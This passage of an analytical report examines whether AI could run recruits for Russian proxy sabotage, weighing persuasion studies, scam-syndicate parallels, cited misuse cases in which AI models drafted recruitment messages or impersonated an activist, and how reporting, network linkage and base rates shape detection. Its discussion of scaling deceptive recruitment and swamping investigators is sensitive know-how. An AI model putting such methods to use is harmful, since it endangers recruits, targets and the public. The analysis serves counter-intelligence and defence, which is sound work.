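Some volunteers suspected at times that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all dismissed the thought. When the researchers revealed afterwards that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But some volunteers may have half noticed and not minded, since they had nothing to lose. A recruit risking prison might care more, though perhaps not if he only wants his 400 euros.

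The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Repeating the study with current models would probably produce even more convincing conversation, but it would not solve the more basic problem that the volunteers agreed to something free, legal and easy to undo.

### Which parts of handling this covers

A handler's early work resembles the contact stage of the scam. He answers people who respond to an advertisement, finds out where they live and what they can do, and drops the time-wasters. Most of this is routine, and a mistake loses the network one applicant among many.

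The trust-building stage has a less obvious equivalent, and cheap sabotage may hardly have one. A recruiter like Sasha is open about the work from the start, and someone who wants quick money for painting a wall doesn't need a week of friendly conversation. Building trust, the AI's best-documented skill, is therefore of little use in the most common kind of job.

AI would be much more useful for deceiving people. The handler who tricked a Ukrainian woman into carrying a parcel bomb did much the same work as a romance scammer, though the result was a killing rather than a theft. A network that relied on such deceptions could gain a lot from AI even if very few people were willing to commit sabotage for money.

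The extraction stage resembles the moment when a handler needs a recruit to do something dangerous. A recruit about to start a fire may panic, find a guard at the gate or demand more money. The handler has to decide quickly whether to reassure him, change the plan or call it off, and a bad decision could get the recruit arrested or kill someone Moscow didn't intend to kill. The scam syndicates' reasons for using their best people for extraction apply here too.

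| Part of the handler's work | Nearest scam stage | Evidence that AI can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering and screening applicants | Contact | Scam insiders report some automation |
| Keeping someone in contact for days | Trust-building | AI earned more trust than human partners over seven days |
| Getting a small, safe task done | End of trust-building | About ten of 22 people installed an app for the AI, four for the human |
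| Getting a recruit to commit a serious crime | Extraction | No trial, and scam syndicates use senior staff |
| Paying recruits and supplying materials | Extraction | Needs people and bank accounts as well as conversation |

Scams differ from proxy operations in how much money is at stake. A scam victim may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it is worth paying a specialist to spend hours on him, but a photograph of an airfield isn't worth that much of anyone's time. A network might therefore let an AI run minor jobs from start to finish and accept a high failure rate, while keeping people in charge of arson and bombings.

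### Whether AI can get people to accept a cost

A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of AI against much better persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On political questions, the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

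The last of the four experiments measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation that typically took ten minutes. People who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than those who had chatted about something unrelated, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

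Most of the AI's threefold advantage over the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. This smaller difference is more relevant to sabotage, where the important step is getting someone to agree at all, and a larger commitment from someone who has already agreed to start a fire adds little.

The donors also decided immediately after the conversation. A recruit usually has to travel, buy materials and wait, which gives him time to reconsider. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave. This suggests that a single good conversation isn't enough for a job months away. But a real handler would keep in touch during those months, so the follow-up doesn't show that an AI handler's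 influence would fade as quickly.

The researchers also found that the AI probably succeeded at changing opinions because it wrote far more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI handler posing as a person would face much the same limit, but it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and so presumably more persuasive than most recruiters.

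Facts and arguments may also matter less to a saboteur than to someone thinking about government policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effect on people's opinions didn't predict its effect on their actions.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about measures of trust. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average pledge was about £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without any discussion, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

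This is consistent with the fundraising result, because Maier and colleagues asked the AI to advise people, not to persuade them. The AI endorsed the person's existing plan, openly or by implication, in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI. But the study shows that people can trust an AI more without acting differently, so the trust scores in the romance-scam trial are weak evidence about what a recruit would do.

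Maier and colleagues also found that only 64 per cent of people who received advice from a human believed their adviser was human, even though the researchers had told them so. By 2026, many people evidently suspected a machine when there wasn't one. If recruits are equally suspicious, human handlers will have to overcome that doubt too, which would make being a machine less of a disadvantage.

### What a conversation costs

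In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, had ten language models play a dishonest seller who offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent. Eight of the models played the part in almost every conversation.

Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment, or roughly 1.5 cents per conversation when failed ones are included. At that price, the $15,000 that Sasha claimed to earn in a month would buy nearly a million conversations. These would be far shorter than a week of trust-building, so the true saving would be smaller. But even at a hundred times the price, the money would cover almost 10,000 conversations, many more than one person could hold in a month.

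The 61 per cent figure is weak evidence of how real people would behave, because the same model played the seller and every buyer, and the simulated buyers had no money to lose. The buyers ranged from credulous to guarded, and only the guarded one, who wanted to be able to trace the seller, put up much resistance.

Squire also found that several models didn't refuse the role but agreed to payment on delivery, which protected the buyer and made the scam fail. A service that used such a model as a handler in a sabotage network could hold thousands of pleasant conversations while getting very few tasks completed. Someone would have to check what the AI was promising people, which would use up some of the human time the AI was supposed to save.

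No trial published by November 2026 seems to combine days of conversation with a request that is expensive or risky for the person who agrees to it. Such a trial would settle whether AI can talk people into dangerous acts. Gressel and colleagues tested a long relationship that ended with a harmless request. Agreeing to the request in the fundraising experiment cost people real money, but at most £1, and the conversation lasted minutes. Ethics boards have good reason to forbid a trial that combines the two, so better evidence will probably have to come from real operations.

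### What state networks have automated

Russian services have automated the first contact with potential recruits. In September 2025, RFE/RL linked two Telegram recruitment bots to the Melodiya Intelligence Center, a unit affiliated with the GRU. The older bot, from 2024, used images of the Eye of Sauron from *The Lord of the Rings*. The newer one was called GRU, and its promotional video addressed Russians living abroad.

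An RFE/RL correspondent posing as a resident of Riga tried the newer bot. It let him choose between Russian and English, then asked for his name, address, occupation and reasons for wanting to join. After he submitted the form, it told him his message had gone to the GRU. Within three minutes, what seemed to be a real person replied, asking how he could help and then requesting photographs of Ukrainian fuel trucks in the port.

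The exchange consisted of a menu and a form, and didn't require a language model. A Czech television report on the same campaign, ČT24's *Jak Rusko verbuje „agenty na jedno použití“ skrze AI boty*, calls the accounts "AI bots" but describes them as pre-programmed accounts that practically anyone could set up. Privet Bot, which recruited Dylan Earl, worked in much the same way.

Simple software can already save a lot of time at this stage. Otakar Foltýn, the Czech government's coordinator for strategic communication, told Czech television that perhaps one person in several dozen, or even several hundred, takes up an offer, and that recruiters then work on that person by chat for some time. If one applicant in a hundred is useful and a handler would need five minutes to collect each applicant's details, a form saves about eight hours for every useful recruit. A language model could ask better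 questions than a form, but it would save little additional time in collecting those details.

The conversation ended badly when the correspondent asked about payment. The operator swore at him, said that love of his homeland should be enough and claimed there were "dozens like you in Riga alone". An AI would probably have been more patient and might have kept him. But if the operator really had dozens of unpaid volunteers in one city, losing one through rudeness would have done him little harm. He had also replied within three minutes, which suggests that he didn't have a long queue of applicants that evening, although one conversation can't show how busy he usually was.

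### AI in real recruitment

A case from Kharkiv, in eastern Ukraine, comes closer to AI-assisted handling. According to LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram*, a 69-year-old man received AI-generated images that portrayed a Ukrainian commander as a Russian collaborator. His Russian handler then arranged for him to get a pistol. He tried to shoot the commander, but the gun didn't fire.

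In this case, AI generated the false evidence used to deceive the man, which once would have taken a skilled forger. LBC doesn't describe an AI conducting the conversation, and it attributes the delivery of the weapon to the handler. The images may have helped persuade the man that he was acting for his country, but it isn't known whether he would have refused without them. The case matters because it shows that AI-generated material can be part of an act as serious as attempted murder, even when a person does the handling.

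Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers better evidence about conversation, because it describes a recruiter who used the company's model. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The recruiter, working in line with the Chinese government's aims, looked for people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and offered them money for information about the units. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the recruiter was a contractor for Chinese state security.

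The operator didn't speak Arabic. Over several days, Anthropic's model Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on how to continue. It had also helped rank people by how approachable they seemed. At the end it prepared the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

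The case strongly supports SCSP's argument about language, because without AI this operator would have needed an Arabic speaker. It gives less support to the idea that one system could run thousands of recruits, because a person was still directing the conversations and Anthropic doesn't say how many people the operator approached or whether any of them agreed. The suspected handover also resembles the way the scam syndicates pass a promising victim to a specialist.

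Another operation let AI do more of the talking. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and to its political wing. An AI agent imitated a real activist on Telegram and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The operators also used AI to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

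Anthropic describes the operation as an effort to recruit inside Iran, but it doesn't identify anyone the AI recruited or sent on a task. The contacts also thought they knew the person writing to them, an advantage that a stranger on Telegram lacks. The operation had managers and a committee that approved its material, so people were still in charge of at least part of the work. No state ran the operation, but a state could copy the method.

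Finding and assessing candidates may be easier to automate than talking to them. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Those investigations were for surveillance, but a recruiter could use similar research to decide whom to approach.

Russian services must have the technical skill to try this. In 2025, SCSP described Russian operatives as cautious users of AI, but Anthropic has since found a Russian-speaking espionage group that automated much of its hacking with AI, including preparing and sending deceptive emails. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the system. The group's targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. If Russia's recruiters still rely on forms and human operators, the likelier reasons are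 that the people running sabotage haven't adopted the hackers' methods, or that cheap human handlers are good enough for them.

None of the court files, press investigations or company reports described so far contains a confirmed case of an AI handling a recruit from the first message to a completed act of sabotage. That is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use other models. Police usually start from the recruit's phone, where a message the handler typed looks the same as one he copied from a chatbot. In the scam compounds, all 34 insiders whom researchers asked about AI said workers were using it every day, but the messages on victims' phones would have seemed to come from a friendly stranger.

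## How volume could expose a network

Any stranger a recruiter approaches could go to the police, and anyone who answers an advertisement could be a journalist or an undercover officer. An AI handler that held far more conversations would run these risks far more often. A network might get away with a few dozen careless approaches, but it seems much less likely to get away with thousands.

### The chance of at least one report

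Suppose each approach has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a useful report, meaning one that gives investigators something to act on. If q is that chance and n is the number of approaches, the chance of at least one useful report is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that one approach goes unreported, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n go unreported. If q is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report is 39 per cent after 100 approaches and 99 per cent after 1,000.

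A network could try to make people less likely to report an approach, but making more approaches would offset the benefit. If q were a tenth as high, at 0.05 per cent, 10,000 approaches would again carry a 99 per cent chance of at least one report. To keep its risk the same, a network that used AI to approach ten times as many people would have to make each approach about a tenth as likely to produce a report.

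AI handlers might even raise q. Human handlers who are short of time tend to drop people who seem sceptical, as the workers in the scam compounds did. An AI handler has time to keep talking to sceptical people, who are presumably the most likely to report. But a patient and friendly AI may annoy fewer people than the operator who swore at RFE/RL's reporter for asking about money.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which makes the risk look more certain than it is. Suppose people in half of all towns report 1 per cent of approaches, and people in the other half report none because they don't trust the police enough. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but a recruiter who made 1,000 approaches in a single town would be reported only about half the time.

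### Reports from the public in Ukraine

Ukraine has the best evidence on how often people report recruiters. In December 2024 the SSU launched a reporting chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man", which Euromaidan Press translates as "Bust FSB agent". According to the SSU, the chatbot asks users which social network or messaging app the recruiter used. RBC-Ukraine's *Спали ФСБешника* explains that it also asks who approached them, what the recruiter wanted done and how to contact him. Those contact details could show investigators that the same account had approached several people.

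The SBU's chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts received about 50 reports in its first week, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*. Euromaidan Press reported that the total had passed 5,000 by April 2025, and LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026) put it above 18,000 ten months later. That is a fairly steady pace of somewhat over 1,000 a month.

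Investigators in Ukraine have had thousands of reports, so recruitment there is far past the point where the formula matters. But q can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many people the recruiters approached. If q were 0.5 per cent, 18,000 reports would imply 3.6 million approaches, while at 5 per cent they would imply 360,000. The SSU also hasn't said how many reports were duplicates or mistakes, or how many led to an arrest.

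Public education can raise q. Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the SSU, told LB.ua that just informing children doesn't work, because they don't follow the news. SSU and police officers instead visited schools and universities and handed out personal phone numbers that students could call at any hour. A few days after a visit in the Ternopil region, a recruiter approached a student, who told a juvenile police officer. Semykina says the report helped the authorities prevent a crime and identify the handler. This is a single success described by the agency that ran the programme, but it shows that one report can be enough to identify a handler.

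Recruiters can also lower q by deceiving recruits about who they are working for. Semykina says that in 2025 Russian handlers began phoning people, mostly over 70, and posing as SSU officers. The callers asked for help against a supposed traitor, such as tracking a soldier or leaving a package under his car. Someone who believes he is working for the SSU has no reason to report the call to the SSU. One retired soldier couldn't believe he had been deceived even after his arrest. An AI handler could therefore make many more approaches of this kind without a matching rise in reports.

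The SSU says "the enemy" created fake copies of its chatbot to undermine it. The SSU has an interest in presenting the chatbot as a threat to Russia, but if the claim is true, somebody on the Russian side thought the reports were doing enough damage to be worth disrupting.

### Knowing about a campaign and finding its agents

People who report a recruiter's approach have usually refused it, because those who accept have good reason to keep quiet. A report therefore normally gives investigators the account the recruiter used, but they still have to find out who else he wrote to. Even 100 reports about the same account would mostly identify people who had refused.

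Ukraine's authorities appear to solve far more sabotage and terrorism cases than they prevent. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU launches new campaign against Russian recruitment of Ukrainians*, the SSU had recorded more than 300 Russian sabotage and terrorist attempts in 2026 by August. The authorities had uncovered 249 of them and prevented 84. The exact meaning of "uncovered" is unclear, but it presumably includes cases that the police solved after an attack. If so, the authorities solved about 83 per cent of the known cases but prevented at most 28 per cent.

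There was also a great deal of sabotage while the reports were coming in. The SSU counts more than 1,400 crimes that Russia has commissioned in Ukraine since 2023, about 800 of them in 2025, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*. Well over 10,000 reports must have arrived that year. There might have been even more attacks without the reports, but public awareness of the campaign didn't end it.

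The number of reports is also a poor guide to how many agents investigators will find. The SSU says that Russia recruited 365 minors between 2024 and 2026, or 26.4 per cent of all recruits (RBC-Ukraine, *Спецслужби РФ вербують дітей онлайн*). That implies about 1,380 known recruits in total, compared with 18,000 reports by early 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and the SSU must have found many of these recruits by means other than reports.

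Journalists have had little difficulty reaching recruiters outside Ukraine, although failed attempts rarely make the news. Reporters from OCCRP and its partners created a fictional 26-year-old Estonian with a social media profile and a forged identity document. They showed his conversation with the recruiter to five security agencies in four countries, and four of the agencies said it closely resembled cases they had seen.

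The agencies clearly understood the method, but the Privet Bot account had kept recruiting. It had been in contact with Dylan Earl before the London warehouse fire, and British police arrested Earl in April 2024. On 7 July, a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers advertised Privet Bot again, and the invented Estonian was talking to its operator on 10 July. Either the arrest didn't lead the authorities to shut the account down, or they chose to leave it open.

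Telegram restricted the channels that advertised Privet Bot only after the journalists asked about them that September. A Telegram spokesman told OCCRP that no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official procedure, and that the company normally removes properly reported content within an hour. If that is true, an EU authority could have disrupted the advertising much earlier by reporting the channels.

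The authorities may have had good reasons to wait. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, studied a two-year Canadian investigation in which police seized 11 drug shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. Delaying the arrests let investigators keep listening as the smugglers responded to each loss. Waiting is much riskier with sabotage than with drug shipments, because an arsonist whom police miss may kill someone.

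Journalists can also identify people around a network without finding its agents. A reporter from Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent Russian outlet, contacted another Telegram bot that asked for information about military sites and received a reply within 30 minutes. According to Meduza's *‘We need eyes and ears’*, Novaya Gazeta Europe identified the user who promoted the bot most often as Ksenia Temnik, head of the legal department at Crimea's military enlistment office. When the reporter asked her whether Russian soldiers ran the bot, she said they were "definitely our guys". These findings are valuable evidence of who was responsible, but they don't show who else had contacted the bot.

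Undercover conversations can also reveal targets. Recruiters offered Vot Tak's reporters jobs in four EU countries, including burning the office of a Ukrainian community organisation in Riga for $3,000. Police who know the target can protect it without knowing whom the recruiter will ask next. Other conversations are too vague to help. In the Czech Republic, one of the reporters' contacts asked about buying electric igniters, and a month later someone set fire to a drone factory in Pardubice. The Insider doesn't establish a connection, and nobody could have known from the question alone which factory to guard.

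AI handlers would make undercover work easier in one respect, because they could answer every fake applicant. Christopher Nehring's proposal to plant a hundred AI-generated recruits would then do little to waste the handlers' time, but the fake recruits could still collect the tasks, contact details and payment instructions that the network gives to real ones.

### What linkage does to the numbers

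The value of a report depends on how agents are linked to each other. The earlier figures can show this if we also assume that one approach in ten produces an agent. The reports come only from people who refuse, so a report exposes an agent only if something links that agent to the person who refused.

In an unconnected network, a report exposes no agents. Ordinary police work would still catch some, but if it caught a constant share, the number who escaped would grow with the number of approaches.

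In a fully linked network, all agents share the same handler, account or payment route, and a single useful report exposes them all. The average number of undetected agents is then the number recruited multiplied by the chance that nobody has made a useful report.

| Approaches | Chance of at least one report | Agents recruited | Undetected if unconnected | Average undetected if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
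| 100 | 39% | 10 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 63% | 20 | 20 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Practically 0 |

At 1,000 approaches, investigators are almost certain to learn of either network. The unlinked one still has 100 agents, while the linked one has probably lost all of its agents. Beyond about 200 approaches, the added risk to a fully linked network outweighs the added recruits.

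Human handlers fall between these extremes because each can run only a limited number of agents. Suppose ten handlers approach 100 people each, and exposing one handler reveals only his own ten agents. On average, investigators would expose about four of the ten handlers, and about 61 of the 100 agents would remain undetected. If a single AI handler did all the work through one account, an average of 0.7 agents would remain undetected. The limit on a handler's time therefore protects the network as well as restricting it, because one discovery can expose only that handler's agents.

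Full linkage is a strong assumption, though. If a discovery let investigators identify only nine in ten of the linked agents, 10,000 approaches would still leave about 100 undetected, as many as the unconnected network gets from 1,000. More approaches shrink the network only if investigators can find nearly every linked agent. Otherwise, linkage reduces the number who escape detection, but that number still grows as approaches increase.

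How quickly the authorities act on a report also matters. On average, the first useful report would come at about the 200th approach, so a network that lost its account immediately would rarely reach 1,000. But if the authorities took two weeks to act, a person making ten approaches a day would add 140 in that time, and an AI making 1,000 a day would add 14,000. At one agent per ten approaches, the person would recruit 14 more agents and the AI 1,400. Full linkage might eventually expose all 1,400, but some would already have carried out their tasks.

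It is uncertain how strongly real networks are linked. Ukrainian investigators have found up to nine agents under one handler, and one broker paid all three saboteurs in RUSI's example. The accounts that post recruitment advertisements are often short-lived, but The Insider reports that Vot Tak found about 1.9 million messages that named one profile as the contact. Those messages offered to buy Telegram accounts or promised easy money, so the profile may belong to a trader who supplies recruiters and many other customers. Still, even a network that often replaces its accounts needs some contact that lasts longer than the posts, because applicants must be able to reply to someone.

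Linkage also depends on legal access to records, because the name of a handler's account is of limited use if investigators can't find out whom it contacted. In September 2024 Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced that the company would share data with authorities in response to valid legal requests, according to OCCRP. If Telegram responds quickly and still holds the relevant records, a report about an account could lead investigators to the people who accepted its offers.

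### Research on efficiency and secrecy

Criminologists have studied a broader version of this problem. Members of a secret group need to communicate to act, but each contact gives investigators another chance to find them. Morselli, Giguère and Petit called this the efficiency/security trade-off in a 2007 paper that compared a drug-importation network with the network behind the September 2001 attacks. They argued that the right balance depends on how long a group can wait between actions. Smugglers want to be paid soon, so they communicate more and accept the greater exposure. Terrorists can spend years preparing one attack, so they can communicate less.

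Proxy networks don't fit either type well. The recruits want quick money, like the smugglers, but the state that employs them can wait. Two cases were also weak evidence for a general theory. Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026), note that later evidence does not consistently support a sharp divide between terrorist and criminal networks. Nick Crossley, who studies covert networks, likewise points out that their structures vary because groups use different strategies to stay secret and work under very different conditions.

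Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, used mathematics to look for the best pattern of contacts, scoring each pattern by multiplying its secrecy by its efficiency at passing on information. Secrecy is the share of members likely to stay hidden after investigators expose one of them, and efficiency is higher when messages pass through fewer people.

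If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best pattern is either a star, in which everyone else communicates only with a central person, or a complete network, in which everyone communicates with everyone else. Which is better depends on the chance that investigators detect a given contact between two members. With ten people and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the star keeps about 76 per cent of members hidden and scores 0.56 for information, so its overall score is 0.42. The complete network scores a perfect 1 for information but keeps only 18 per cent hidden, so its overall score is 0.18. At a 20 per cent chance, the complete network scores 0.72 overall and the star 0.48. The two are equal at 50 per cent.

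A handler who directs recruits separately over Telegram is at the centre of a star, an arrangement the model seems to favour when police are good at intercepting messages. But the model counts only the exposed person's direct contacts, so an arrested agent might lead police to the handler but no further. If investigators could then find each of the handler's other agents with the same 80 per cent chance, only about 30 per cent of the star's members would stay hidden, instead of 76 per cent.

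Some other assumptions also fit badly. A recruit who sets a fire in Vilnius is much easier to expose than an officer in Moscow. Lindelauf and colleagues also tested a version in which a member's position affects the risk of exposure. The best patterns then included a reinforced ring, which would require agents to communicate with one another, and low-level agents mostly don't need to. The handler only needs to give instructions and see the results, so a proxy network doesn't need many of the contacts that make other secret groups vulnerable.

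Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to organize crime*, argue that sharing information within a criminal organisation can build trust and make it more efficient, but also leaves it more exposed to the police. Their model can explain both hierarchies and separate cells. A network of strangers is protected by its separation but has very little trust, which may be one reason so many recruits take an advance and vanish.

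Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off between efficiency and security by simulating drug-trafficking groups over five years, using details from a police investigation of a Camorra group in Naples. Some groups put efficiency first, some put security first and others fell in between. The efficient groups did better when police made relatively few arrests. As arrests increased, the secure groups became more likely to survive, partly because their lower exposure delayed the arrests.

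This suggests that a large, loosely protected proxy network might do well in a country that makes few arrests and badly in one that makes many. But the simulation drew on a single investigation, and its secure groups recruited people they trusted, which a network that hires strangers can't do. Drug traffickers also have to keep earning money to survive, while a state can keep paying for sabotage after a wave of arrests. Its network may therefore recover from losses that would ruin a criminal group.

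### What an AI provider might notice

The company that provides the language model could expose an AI handler. Human handlers don't need such a company. When twenty people recruit agents over Telegram, their conversations sit in separate accounts, and each recruit sees only his own. A network that used a company's hosted model would send all its conversations to that company. In thousands of them, the model might follow the same instructions and offer strangers money for similar jobs. One message asking for a photo of a port may look innocent, but 1,000 similar requests from one customer would look much more suspicious.

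If the provider noticed the pattern, it could probably find the customer's other conversations, which would come close to the fully linked case in the table. The provider might find them while recruits were still discussing their tasks, which would help with prevention, the weakest part of the Ukrainian figures. It would not necessarily know who the recruits were, so the police would still have to match the conversations to real people.

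Anthropic found a recruiter looking for informants in Syria, which shows that a provider can catch this kind of activity. A fully automated network would presumably give the provider more to examine than that human recruiter did. However, Anthropic's report can't show how many similar recruiters the company missed.

Greater volume may not expose a network. Telegram was in a good position to notice Privet Bot, whose advertisements appeared at least eight times in a year on a large public channel, yet it acted only after journalists asked questions. An AI company might look harder, but it would have to search an enormous number of ordinary conversations and would risk false alarms. It also can't see conversations that run on somebody else's model. AI handlers might leave fewer traces in common than human handlers do. If so, greater volume would not make the agents easier to link, although a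 shared payment route could still connect them.

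## How volume could overwhelm investigators

The argument that volume exposes a network assumes that investigators act on useful reports. A detective who can look into every report when he gets five a week has to choose among them when he gets five hundred, and he will often choose badly because most behaviour that looks suspicious is innocent. An AI handler might then protect a network's agents by hiding them among thousands of people who talked to a recruiter and did nothing.

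### Base rates

The base rate is the share of real cases among everything a detection system examines. Suppose police have a list of a million suspicious contacts, such as replies to Telegram posts offering easy money, and 100 of them come from real recruits. Suppose they also have an extremely good test, which catches 99 per cent of recruits and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

The test catches 99 of the 100 recruits. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a detective needs a full day to check each alarm and works 220 days a year, the police need about 46 detectives for a year to find 99 people. If a check takes an hour, they need about six.

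More volume doesn't always make this worse. It depends on whether the AI handlers bring in more recruits or only more conversations.

| Invented scenario | Contacts | Real recruits | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Ten times the contacts, same recruits | 10 million | 100 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
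| Ten times the contacts and recruits | 10 million | 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Same contacts, ten times the recruits | 1 million | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

The second row is the worst case for investigators, and we would expect it if networks are short of willing people. The extra conversations would then lead to few extra tasks but would still give existing agents more cover.

However, police rarely have to search a million people at random. If they identify a handler's account that 500 people wrote to, and 50 of those people accepted a job, the same test gives about 50 true alarms and four or five false ones. Finding suspects through a handler's account therefore helps far more than a slightly better test would. Large numbers of contacts protect a network best when investigators can't connect its agents to one another or can't get the records.

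Base rates also matter less after an attack, because the police can start with a burnt building and work backwards. But they still have to recognise the fire as sabotage. In the London warehouse case, a trainee detective raised the alarm after realising that Ukrainians owned the business and that it held communications devices used by the military, according to The Independent's *Russia’s sabotage campaign seeks to overwhelm Europe*. A detective with many more ordinary fires to examine could easily have missed this.

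### Watching a known officer

Mulligan, the former CIA officer, describes a similar problem in street surveillance. People in every city drop paper cups on the ground every day, and very occasionally a case officer leaves one as a dead drop, a way of leaving something hidden for an agent to collect later. Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system, with or without AI, could tell that cup from the others. A security service can't investigate everyone who drops litter, but it can investigate every cup that a known or suspected intelligence officer drops.

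This shortcut works because hardly any dropped cups contain secrets, but one dropped by a spy is much more likely to. Mulligan expects AI to make watching known officers cheaper, with cameras outside their homes, small drones that follow them around the clock, and software that identifies anyone they pass in the street. He concludes that protecting an officer's cover will become more important.

Hiring strangers over a messaging app removes the shortcut. The officer can stay in Russia, out of reach of the cameras, and the person on the street has never met him. Expulsions may have added to this problem, because they presumably left European services with fewer known officers to follow. MI5's Ken McCallum now puts the number of Russian officials expelled since the invasion at 1,000, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

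Estonia's experience shows that strangers are harder to watch than locals. State prosecutor Triinu Olev-Aas told AP that attackers there used to be mostly locals known to the police, but within about a year they were mostly foreigners the police didn't know. In January 2025, recruits who had never been to Estonia before set fire to a supermarket and a Ukrainian restaurant. The Moldovan man who set the restaurant fire and his accomplice got through Latvia, Lithuania and Poland before police caught them in Italy.

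Someone unknown to the police in one country may be well known to the police in another. Polish officials blame the November 2025 railway attack on Yevgeny Ivanov, whom a Ukrainian court had convicted in his absence of plotting arson for Russian military intelligence. Poland's interior minister said Ivanov was able to enter because Ukraine hadn't told Polish officials about the conviction. Ukraine's security service said it cooperates closely with its allies. In Latvia, the man who set fire to the Museum of the Occupation had left prison only a month earlier.

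Sharing criminal records would therefore restore part of the shortcut. It wouldn't help with a teenager who has never been in trouble, and AI handlers could make such people easier to find and manage.

### How busy investigators already are

The most direct statements about workload come from AP's investigation *Russia wants to drain Europe's investigative resources with its sabotage campaign* (December 2025), which counted 145 incidents that Western officials linked to a Russian campaign of disruption in Europe. Its reporters spoke to more than 40 European and NATO officials from 13 countries. According to the version in The Independent, the head of a major European intelligence service said investigating Russian interference now took as much of the agency's time as terrorism. Another official said the number of plots was overstretching some law enforcement agencies.

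Both officials were anonymous, and neither gave a figure in hours. But AP's total, like the ICCT's, comes to only about three incidents a month. If this is already straining police forces, the main reason must be how long each case takes, and perhaps also the many suspected cases that never reach AP's list. Even doubling the number of attacks might then be enough for an AI handler to cause serious trouble.

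MI5 has published more figures than most services. In October 2025, MI5 (2025) described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and fast-rising state threats. Reuters (2025) reported that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen 35 per cent. A year later, McCallum said that MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years and that the service was devoting more resources to these threats than during the Cold War, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iranian ‘aggression’ in UK targets Jews, says MI5 boss* (2026). Quadrupling in ten years is growth of about 15 per cent a year. He also said that MI5 was now countering as many state threats as terrorist ones, according to LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026).

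These figures are weaker evidence of overload than they seem. "State threats" includes Chinese espionage and Iranian plots as well as Russian sabotage, and MI5's operations against Iran alone led to more than 50 arrests in the year before the 2026 speech. If a service's caseload and staff both quadruple, its staff are no busier per person than before. BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* says that MI5 and the police were even more stretched in the mid-2000s, almost to breaking point, and suggests that they may cope now because they have more resources and use them better. The heads of security services also have a reason to stress how busy they are, because they have budgets to defend.

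Court results are consistent with investigators being overloaded, but they could have other explanations. In March 2025, AP's *Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe* reported that prosecutors had brought charges or won convictions in about a quarter of the cases it covered. In many more, no culprit had been publicly identified. Investigators may have lacked time, or they may have known who was responsible but been unable to reach them or unwilling to name them.

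Europol, the EU's police agency, says in its organised crime assessment, *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), that outside powers often pursue hybrid threats through criminal proxies. It does not measure how much work this trend causes. Its cybercrime report, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), warns that data has often gone by the time investigators ask an online service for it. Encryption slows them down further.

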